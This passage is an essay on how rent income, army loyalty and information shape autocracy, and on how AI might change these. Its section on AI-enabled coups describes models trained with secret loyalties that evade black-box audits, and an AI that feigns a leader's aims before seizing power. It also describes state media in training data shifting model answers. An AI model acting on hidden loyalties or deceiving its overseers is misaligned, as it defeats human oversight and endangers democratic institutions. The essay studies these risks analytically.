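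Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that, in this account, an elite cannot buy off some of the poor and ignore the rest. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on the origins of democracy and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, giving more weight to the need for willing soldiers, educated workers and taxes to pay for wars. Smith (2022) expects leaders to widen the coalition if they mainly fear a popular uprising and to shrink it if they mainly fear a coup.

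### Governments that live on rent

In this literature, rent is income, such as oil revenue, that a state receives without needing the work or consent of its citizens. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state" in 1970, and later writers applied the idea to much of the Middle East. A government that does not need to tax people has less reason to bargain with them.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model gives governments two kinds of revenue. Tax revenue rises when citizens are healthy, informed and free to move. Income from oil, minerals or foreign aid, which they call free resources, does not depend on the citizens' condition. Freedom of speech and assembly makes an economy more productive, but it also helps people organise a revolt. A leader who faces unrest can therefore expand these freedoms to satisfy people or cut them to make it harder for people to organise. Cutting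 them reduces tax revenue but not oil income, so repression is cheaper for a leader with plenty of oil.

They tested this on data from about 130 countries between 1962 and 1999, though the figures on civil liberties and access to information covered a shorter period. In countries with the smallest coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil income or aid worth 10 percent of the economy was associated with a modest decline in freedoms and openness five years later, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Countries with large coalitions showed no significant effect. In countries with unrest, oil was also associated with a shrinking coalition, but the change was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call their measure of unrest primitive, since it only tracks whether protests, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more frequent.

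The wider dispute about oil is about which years and which comparisons to use. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) covers 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and finds that those more dependent on oil exports were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. It finds some support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage, it pays for police and soldiers, and it brings growth without the education and new occupations that usually make people more politically active.

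Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark shows little about the effect of oil, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used records going back to 1800 to follow individual countries as their dependence on oil and minerals changed. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian when their dependence grew. Some of their results even suggested that resources helped democracy.

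Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Haber and Menaldo had assumed that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries. Andersen and Ross agreed that there might have been no oil curse before the 1970s, but found a strong one from about 1980. They attributed the change to governments in the Middle East, Africa and Latin America taking control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

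The reply is persuasive because it can explain both earlier results, although many other things changed in the 1970s. It implies that the danger comes less from the resource than from income that goes straight to a government.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, the first reason disappears. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their products. They would have little financial reason to pay for schools, hospitals or reliable courts, and a country that still did so might fall behind its competitors.

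Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, whereas AI and robots might eventually replace many of those people. Oil can run out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

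Their own examples show that rent alone does not determine how well rulers provide for their subjects. They cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s on. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea reduced them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some oil-rich autocracies provided generous welfare because the danger of revolt gave rulers a reason to spend money on their subjects.

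Drago and Laine answer that advanced AI could remove this danger too, because surveillance would reveal plots early and armed drones could defeat an uprising. This is the most important step in their argument, because a ruler who needs neither people's work nor their obedience has no selfish reason to look after them. But it depends on AI replacing police and soldiers as well as taxpayers, a much larger change than automating offices and factories.

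### Would elections still protect people?

Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies. In the case he thinks more likely, which he calls quasi-automation, AI replaces all workers except the most highly skilled. In the other, AI replaces everyone, and all income goes to those who own capital. Both cases increase inequality, which makes the rich more afraid of what voters might do. But both also raise average income in advanced economies, and Boix found that no democracy with an income above $10,000 per person broke down between 1800 and 2007. Half of the 69 breakdowns happened in countries below $2,500.

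That record is reassuring only if high income itself protects democracy. In the twentieth century, wealth generally came with a large middle class whose work employers needed. Boix accepts that if equality was what protected democracy, rich countries could lose that protection while becoming richer. He doubts it, partly because other research finds that inequality does little harm to democracy in highly developed countries.

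Boix also relies on elections to correct the damage. Politicians who want to be reelected have a reason to help workers who lose their jobs, for instance by paying for training or redistributing income. This works only if politicians answer to voters rather than donors. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012. Owners of AI could use such influence to block taxes and keep out competitors. This would be a danger even if the government had no say over who may release a model.

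Poorer countries have fewer defences. Robots could let companies move factories back to their customers in rich countries, leaving poorer countries with fewer jobs and less to tax. Boix expects AI to weaken existing democracies in poorer countries and to make new ones less likely.

Von Knebel is more pessimistic about rich countries too. Elites once gained from sharing power because they needed mass armies and educated workers, so automation would reduce democracy's benefits to them and leave its drawbacks. But von Knebel notes that cheap autonomous weapons could spread to private groups and give rulers a new reason to fear their citizens, though the harm would be terrible. The argument draws on a review of earlier research and has no new data. Von Knebel also acknowledges that the historical evidence is limited, since modern democracy has existed for only a small part of history.

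The two accounts differ on whether AI wealth can move. Boix expects digital know-how to cross borders easily, which should make its owners less afraid of democracy. Von Knebel thinks AI could be more like an oilfield, with the wealth stuck in one place. Both are partly right, because a developer can copy a model's weights to another country in hours, while a data centre needs land, electricity and chips that a government can seize or block. When owners can easily escape a tax, they have less to fear from elections, but voters can also get less money from them.

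### Who would own the income, and could a legislature tax it?

By Andersen and Ross's explanation, whether AI income is like oil income depends mainly on who owns the source. In most oil-rich autocracies the state owns the oil, and the ruler can get the money without anyone voting on it. AI income today mostly goes to private companies, and governments get their share by taxing profits, wages and sales. In a democracy, those taxes require a law. In this respect AI is closer to oil in Texas, where private owners hold much of the oil and the state legislature taxes what they produce.

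AI may also produce less rent than the comparison with oil suggests. An oil producer with cheap wells can make a large profit at the world price. But if several AI developers offer similar models, competition will push prices down towards the cost of running the models, and much of the gain will go to customers. Developers would make large profits only if one or a few of them stayed well ahead, or if a government kept competitors out.

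For most countries, the immediate problem could be too little AI revenue. A country that imports AI services from American companies could lose income tax as its workers lose their jobs, while collecting little tax from the companies whose services replaced them. Its government would be poorer but would still depend on its citizens, because it would have no AI rents to fund itself.

A legislature's power to tax AI also depends on when the money arrives. Norway had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The United States and other rich democracies are in the same position with AI as Norway was with oil, provided that their elections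 and legislatures keep working while the money grows.

AI income resembles oil income much more closely if the executive can collect it on its own authority. It could nationalise developers, take shares in them or charge them for licences. Charging for licences requires no change of ownership, only the power to refuse them and companies willing to pay. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. Congress had not voted on the arrangement. The expected sums were very small compared with federal revenue of about $5 trillion a year, nearly all of it from taxes, so the government still depended on its taxpayers.

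## Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

Even a ruler with plenty of money depends on soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and they could refuse. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is most dangerous if AI can replace these enforcers as well as taxpayers. The effect of replacing them depends on how much they restrain rulers now, and the way most dictators have fallen suggests that they matter a great deal.

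### How dictators lose office

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that every dictator has two problems: controlling the majority, who have no share in power, and sharing power with the allies who help him control them. No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him.

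Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by unconstitutional means, which leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
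| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, so not all of the 205 coups were military. They include the Soviet leadership's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that, of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period, about a third followed official rules or conventions and almost half involved the military.

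Allies can also lose their hold over a dictator. If he takes power in small steps and nobody stops him, he may become too strong to remove. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke, Saddam Hussein until a foreign invasion overthrew him, and Muammar Gaddafi until an uprising did. Their inner circles never removed them, so human enforcers do not always provide a check.

### The guardianship dilemma

In most dictatorships, police and security agencies do the everyday work of repression. They have too few people to stop tens of thousands of protesters, as Svolik (2012) explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, so in an emergency the ruler needs the army. But an army strong enough to save him could also overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

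Tunisia's presidents limited their army's power by keeping it small, badly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, President Ben Ali ordered the army to help the police. The army's chief of staff refused, and Ben Ali fled the country. Egypt's rulers relied on the army much more, and its officers gained privileges and businesses of their own.

A simple inequality describes the choice of a general who could attempt a coup. Let w be the value of everything he can expect if he stays loyal, p the chance that a coup would succeed, and V the value of ruling the country. If a failed coup would leave him with nothing, he stays loyal as long as

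w ≥ pV.

Suppose ruling is worth 100, and the army's chance of success equals its strength divided by the combined strength of the army and the ruler's own guard.

| Army's strength compared with the guard | Chance that a coup succeeds | Least that loyalty must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 33% | 33 |
| Equal | 50% | 50 |
| Three times as strong | 75% | 75 |
| Nine times as strong | 90% | 90 |

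A stronger army therefore costs more to keep loyal, apart from the price of its weapons. The ruler can also make coups harder to organise, for example by splitting the army into units that cannot easily communicate. If attempting a coup leaves the general 10 worse off whether or not it succeeds, every figure in the last column falls by 10.

Researchers disagree about when the dilemma becomes dangerous. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, focus on whether the ruler can keep promises. Where people fight bitterly over public spending, a government may be unable to guarantee its generals' future pay, and will then keep the army smaller than national defence requires. This prevents coups completely in their model, so the model cannot explain why coups happen.

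*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) predicts that the army will intervene in politics most often when the threat from the population is moderate, and its data on many countries support this. When there is little opposition, the government doesn't need soldiers at home, and when the threat is huge, it gives the army whatever it wants. Between these extremes, generals threaten to intervene and governments gamble that they won't. In 1936, a Cuban president vetoed a bill that would have given the army a bigger role in rural schools, and Congress removed him at the army chief's request.

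Elected governments can take the same gamble. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced an army chief to resign in 1998, soon after a landslide victory. He was much less popular when he tried to dismiss the next one in 1999, and Svolik notes that the army overthrew him.

McMahon and Slantchev's *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) argues that a greater threat does not by itself make a coup more likely, because a general who seizes power also inherits the country's enemies. Suppose a general values power at 100 and loyalty at 60, and would lose 10 by attempting a coup. If his army is three times as strong as the guard, the coup has a 75% chance of success. With no enemy, it is worth 75 − 10 = 65, so he rebels. If the country also faces an enemy that the army has only an even chance of defeating, and defeat would leave him with nothing, the value of loyalty halves to 30. The expected gain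 from a coup also halves, to 37.5, but he would still lose the full 10 by attempting it. The coup is then worth 27.5, so he stays loyal.

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can choose a safe level of military spending. The danger arises when the generals know more about the enemy than he does. If he overestimates the enemy, he may pay for an army strong enough to overthrow him, with no serious enemy to deter it from a coup. If he underestimates the enemy, he will be safe from the army but may lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev point to studies in which coups are less common during wars and crises, when the threat is obvious to everyone. This support is indirect, since it is hard to measure how far rulers and generals disagree.

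In all of these models, disloyalty means a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it has little reason to rescue a dictator unless the rebels threaten the whole elite. This describes Ben Ali's fall better than a theory of coups does.

### Why soldiers watch each other

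A soldier's choice also depends on what he expects the others to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven of them in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises his conclusion that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle or an election. Officers don't want to fire on their comrades or end up on the losing side, so they support whoever they think will win.

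This is why plotters hurry to capture the radio station. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Singh advises them to use the broadcast to announce that they have already won, rather than to justify themselves. The claim may come true if enough officers believe it. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, is less convinced that broadcasting matters so much. In 2016 Turkish plotters captured the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, but their coup still failed. She suggests that a regime's popularity may decide whether anyone believes the announcement.

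Orders to attack a crowd similarly depend on expectations. On 8 October 1989 East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, told regional party chiefs to prevent any further "riots". For the next day's demonstration in Leipzig, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, secret police, soldiers and members of the factory militia. According to the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the authorities planned to keep a march from forming or, if that failed, to split it up, surround the parts and arrest the leaders.

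More than 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister to agree that his forces would only protect themselves. The acting local party chief telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main railway station. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had already passed the station. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

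Half of the militiamen the authorities had called up stayed at home or changed sides. Hertle quotes a report on the mood among Leipzig's police the next day, when many thought that police methods could no longer deal with the protests. But this was not a mutiny, and Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the commanders' will to act. Accounts differ on who made the decision not to act. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, the acting party chief withdrew the order on his own authority after failing to reach Honecker. In either version, the government in Berlin needed willing people in Leipzig to carry out its plan.

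### Three ways AI could remove the check

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state without persuading any soldiers to help. It argues that this could happen in established democracies as well as dictatorships, and describes three routes.

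**Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. This could begin without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. A ruler has to give a general more for his loyalty than the general could expect from a coup, but a machine built to obey needs no such payment. In the inequality above, the ruler could then have a very strong army without paying more for its loyalty.

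Replacing civil servants with AI would also weaken a check on rulers, even if soldiers were still human. Officials can delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist about it, and some of them run elections. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for every minor offence.

**Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company, most likely a senior executive, could train a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. If the company used that model to build its successors, they could inherit the hidden loyalty and pass it on until it reached military systems. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that American courts have not yet decided whether the main computer-crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

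A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy. They might take control of an army's robots or secretly build their own. An elected leader could instead use such a system to win elections by large margins and find weaknesses in the constitution.

These routes require different capabilities, some of which already exist.

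| Route | What it requires | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Machines that can do the work of soldiers or officials, and that an army or government uses widely | AI can do much office work, but no army could hold a capital without human soldiers |
| Secret loyalty | A hidden goal that survives testing, in a model that important institutions use | Experimental models with narrow hidden loyalties |
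| Exclusive access | A large lead in hacking, weapons design or strategy | Models with advanced hacking abilities, including some that the public cannot use, but several competing developers |

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all three routes needed AI far more capable than anything then available. Software has since come much closer to meeting the requirements than robots have. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question a model usually missed the loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably caught the planted examples.

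### Would it work?

An AI system might refuse to help with a coup. Forethought wants developers to train models to reject such requests and to obey the law. But in a constitutional crisis, people disagree about what the law requires. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes legal confusion even about a human American commander who defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home. A developer would have to settle such questions in advance or train the AI to use its own judgement, which generals may not want.

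Human refusals also vary from person to person. Half of the Leipzig militiamen stayed away, and no one in Berlin could have known beforehand how many would. Thousands of copies of one model would be much more likely to obey together or refuse together, and a leader could test them in private before giving a real order. He would no longer have to worry about soldiers watching one another to decide whether to obey. Reliable refusals could therefore protect a society better than soldiers' consciences do, but only if the leader cannot retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one.

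Another objection is that a would-be dictator's opponents will have AI too. Forethought accepts that groups with equal capabilities could keep each other in check, but it expects access to become more concentrated because costs are rising, because AI that improves AI could put one developer far ahead, and because a government might merge the leading projects. Several companies still compete at the frontier. Their rivalry is a good defence against someone who relies on exclusive access, but a weaker one against a president whose robots already surround the parliament, because an opposition party with an equally good model would still have no troops.

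For now, the best reason to doubt a sudden AI coup is that armies consist of people. Forethought replies that only part of an army would need to be automated, since a few battalions have been enough for some coups. Those coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene, and human soldiers might intervene against a president guarded by machines. But they might see no point in fighting if the machines looked certain to win. In the model from Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026), a plotter's weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. If that is right, a small robotic guard at the presidential palace could matter more than a large automated force at the border. These obstacles to a sudden coup do not protect a country from the slower route, in which a leader replaces officials first.

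Finally, an AI system capable of seizing a state might not hand it over. Forethought allows that a leader might unknowingly use a system that only pretended to share his aims, and rule for a while until it took power itself. A cautious plotter who understood this risk might give up the idea. A reckless one might go ahead anyway, and his coup could still destroy the elected government.

### What a government gate would change

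Government control over who may use AI would affect exclusive access most directly. Without it, a company's executives can use a new model for months before the public can. Review by officials ends that monopoly and lets the officials notice what the executives are doing. But if officials can also keep the model from everyone else, they and the company may be the only ones with access to its most dangerous abilities, or the officials may demand a version without safeguards for themselves.

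How much this widens the route depends on who gets access. Forethought considers it most dangerous for a single actor to have access, and recommends sharing hazardous capabilities with auditors, safety institutes and representatives of all major parties. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. The American order of June 2026 requests 30 days of early access, which would therefore be safer if congressional committees and independent auditors received it along with the president's agencies. A month's lead would also be a much bigger advantage if AI research sped up sharply.

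Requiring government approval before an AI model is released could reduce the risk of secret loyalties, provided that inspectors can examine the model's training data and internals. If they can only ask the model questions, they would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty. Inspection just before release may also come too late if the company has already used a compromised model to build the new one. Officials could abuse the process by demanding a hidden loyalty to the government in return for approval, but they would need the developer's help and the silence of everyone who knew.

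Open loyalty depends more on what armies and ministries buy than on what the public may use. But a government that can block a company's products can use that power to punish the company for refusing to supply obedient ones. A developer's limits on the Pentagon's use of AI have already led to a dispute. A government could instead use its approval power to require that military systems obey the law and come from several independent suppliers.

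Forethought suggests that regulators might have to approve certain dangerous AI projects, so its warning about coups does not rule out all approval requirements. It is much more worried about a government that merges all frontier development into one project. If several developers remain, their models can check one another for hidden loyalties. With only one project, there may be nobody outside it with the skill to inspect its work, and the army would have no other supplier.

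## What rulers need to know and what they hide

A ruler who depends on generals, officials and a quiet public needs to know what they think, but people who fear him have good reason not to tell him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The better a ruler's threats work, the less he can learn about who would desert him. If he jails his critics, he will hear plenty of praise but won't know how much of it is sincere. Wintrobe expected such a ruler to overpay his supporters as well as threaten them, because he cannot tell how little would keep them loyal.

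Rulers can lose power because they are poorly informed. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, blame poor information for the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falkland Islands, Saddam Hussein's annexation of Kuwait, and the mass meeting that Ceaușescu called in December 1989, the day before he fled. Secret police can gather information, but the ruler then has to share power and money with them. Some rulers hold elections they cannot lose partly to find out where they are unpopular. Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that autocracies spent more on education and welfare after a poor election result.

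### Why a stable regime can fall in days

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of what other people might do. It can make a regime look much safer than it is. In an example modelled on one of Kuran's, ten people dislike their government, but most will protest only if enough others already are.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
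|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters needed first, Monday | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never joins |
| Protesters needed first, Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never joins |

On Monday the first person protests alone. On Tuesday the second person is slightly angrier and is now willing to protest with only one other person, so she joins. Two protesters are enough to bring out the third person, who brings out the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. Almost nothing about public opinion changed overnight, but a police report written on Monday evening would have described an eccentric protesting alone.

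Kuran developed this account to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. He cited a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 percent said the revolution had surprised them completely and only 5 percent said they had expected it. But if nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, nobody can use the theory to predict the next revolution, and it is too easy to explain any past one by assuming thresholds that fit.

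### Why some dictators allow a freer press

A free press could tell a ruler what his officials are too frightened to say. But citizens might also learn from it that he is corrupt, or that their neighbours are as angry as they are. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin analysed this trade-off in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). In their model, journalists expose lazy and dishonest officials, so the ruler can reward good work and the country produces more. How much he values the extra production depends on how he earns his money.

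Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a ruler collects 100 in taxes if a free press keeps officials honest and 70 if he censors it. His chance of staying in power is 85 percent with a free press and 95 percent with censorship. Without oil, his expected income is 0.85 × 100 = 85 with a free press and 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 with censorship, so he allows a free press. If he also has 300 in oil income, the figures are 0.85 × 400 = 340 and 0.95 × 370 = 351.5, so he censors. He is indifferent between the two when oil income is 185. The free press still raises his tax revenue by 30, but oil increases the income he would lose if he fell from power.

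The data fit the prediction. Egorov and Sonin summarise the study as finding that more oil means less media freedom in dictatorships but not in democracies. The study followed the same countries over time, so lasting differences such as culture or religion cannot explain the pattern, though other changes during an oil boom might. If AI income ever reached governments as directly as oil money does, rulers would have the same reason to restrict media freedom.

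### What Chinese censors delete

China has no free press, but its leaders have used social media in a similar way. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts, all written by hand, between April and July 2013 to learn what censors remove. Some posts supported the government and some attacked it. Some concerned what the researchers called collective action events, which had brought crowds into the streets or involved people who had organised protests before. These included a village's fight over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. Other posts concerned ordinary policies and scandals, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts and checked which ones appeared and stayed online.

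Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post praised or attacked the government made almost no difference, even when it named leaders. King and colleagues think the central government values criticism because it reveals which local officials are making people angry, and the government can then replace them before anyone protests. The censors also worried about crowds that had nothing to do with politics. In 2011 they deleted posts about a rush to buy salt in one province, where people wrongly believed the iodine in salt would protect them from Japanese radiation.

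Two-thirds of the sites automatically held back some posts for review, but the keyword filters could barely distinguish posts about protests from posts about policy debates, and human censors had to correct the results. The researchers used a software supplier's advice on staffing to estimate that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

Other researchers doubt that criticism matters so little to the censors. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that some of the criticism that stayed online may have been a response to official consultations, in which the government asks the public to comment on its policies. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites research finding that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Random assignment makes the 2013 experiment good evidence of what censors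 did that year, but Xi Jinping had only just become president, and he has allowed much less criticism since.

### Few people look for banned news

China also blocks many foreign news sites, though people can get round the block cheaply. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) studied what happens when they can do so for free. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to keep the ordinary censored internet or to get free tools for bypassing censorship for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with the tools to visit Western news sites, partly by offering small rewards.

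Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Encouragement had a large and lasting effect. Encouraged students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and about 23 percent of those newly exposed to it paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. The encouraged students also knew more about censored events, expected slower economic growth and trusted the government less. More of them planned to go abroad for graduate school, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

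News spread slowly among students. If one student read about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. When Chen and Yang simulated a whole student population, giving everyone free access did not undermine censorship, but giving everyone both access and encouragement informed nearly all of them. So censorship is strong as long as people do not know what they are missing. These findings may not apply more widely, because students in Beijing are younger and better educated than most Chinese people, and the experiment was too small to provoke a response from the government, which could have blocked the tools.

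### Rule by managed opinion

If people rarely look for banned news, a ruler may be able to rely more on persuasion than on terror. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) model such a regime, which they later called an informational autocracy. Citizens want a competent leader but cannot observe competence, so they judge it from their living standards, state propaganda and what better-informed people say in the independent media. If they decide the leader is incompetent, they overthrow him. To prevent this, he can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the silence of the well informed, or police. In the model, he uses force against ordinary citizens only when the other methods no longer work.

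Propaganda of this kind has to be partly true, or people would ignore it. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of daily news reports from Russia's largest state television network. The network did not hide economic facts, but it credited officials for good news and blamed bad news on outside forces.

In later work, including the book *Spin Dictators* (2022), Guriev and Treisman compared dictators who came to power in different decades. Recent dictators killed and imprisoned fewer political opponents, tried harder to conceal the violence they used, and talked more about economic performance than about enemies. Highly educated people in these countries also thought less of their government than everyone else did. The model predicts this if well-informed people know the government is worse than others believe but cannot say so publicly.

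The main criticism is that a government can use little violence and still rule by fear. A government that jails one newspaper editor may never need to jail another, and one that hides its killings will look gentler in the data than it is. Vladimir Putin was a leading example of a spin dictator until 2022, when his government made it a crime to criticise the invasion of Ukraine. China has combined skilful propaganda with the mass detention of Uyghurs. Guriev and Treisman's evidence shows that open terror became less common, but a ruler who manages opinion can return to terror quickly.

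### Does AI end the dilemma?

AI could give rulers information that people would never volunteer. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees in 1989 and still failed to prevent the revolution. Software can scan messages, track payments and phone locations, and flag the few people for an officer to look at. Language models also interpret text far more accurately than the keyword filters of 2013 did, so a government could do much of its censorship with far fewer people. It would depend less on secret policemen who might withhold information, although whoever ran the software could still withhold it.

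Good information about individuals makes targeted repression possible. In the ten-person example, the police could limit Tuesday's protest to two people at most by detaining any one of the first three, because everyone further along the chain would then see too few protesters to join. The political scientist Xu Xu found that Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods, apparently because officials who could identify their opponents had less need to keep everyone content.

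But AI trained on data from frightened people learns from bad data. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could leave autocrats more deluded. Local officials send flattering figures to the capital, and a model trained on those figures produces a forecast that the leader mistakes for independent confirmation. His next policy then leads to more flattering figures. In a democracy, a lost election or a hostile newspaper can interrupt this loop. The essay explains how the error could grow but does not measure it.

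Eddie Yang, another political scientist, tested a related idea with data on Chinese censorship. When people censor themselves, their posts contain fewer clues about what they think, so AI has less to learn from. Yang found that AI censors were less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Their accuracy fell most during crises, when people suddenly said what they had been hiding. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but adding text from freer societies helped. Today's language models learn from text from all over the world, so the problem probably affects them less than the systems Yang tested.

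Economists have a more basic doubt about whether rulers can gather the knowledge they need. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because people hold it in fragments and often cannot put it into words. Félix, Duarte and colleagues apply this argument to dictators in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*. They note that other researchers have linked the use of AI to less unrest, but they think most theories neglect how little a ruler, his allies and his opponents can know. A woman who has never seen a large protest may not know how big one would have to be for her to join, and surveillance cannot detect a threshold she has not yet formed.

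AI therefore seems likely to help a ruler much more with one part of the dilemma, finding people who have already acted against him, than with the other, judging what millions of silent people would do in a crisis. Actions such as organising a meeting or sending money to a dissident leave records that are hard to fake, so AI can find the people responsible. Finding them may be enough for a ruler who can arrest organisers early. He would then make fewer but larger mistakes, because after years of quiet he would believe, and his software would predict, that the public was content.

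### State media and censorship in language models

A language model asked what the Chinese public thinks of its government may repeat some of the government's own words. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched articles written or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because people copy official text across the internet.

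To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an older model whose weights anyone can download, further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, the model gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect.

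Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which answer came from which language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to governments that controlled the media more tightly. The cross-country result is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data their models were trained on. But the retraining experiment shows that the mechanism works, and Waight and colleagues got similar results when they repeated several of the tests on newer models.

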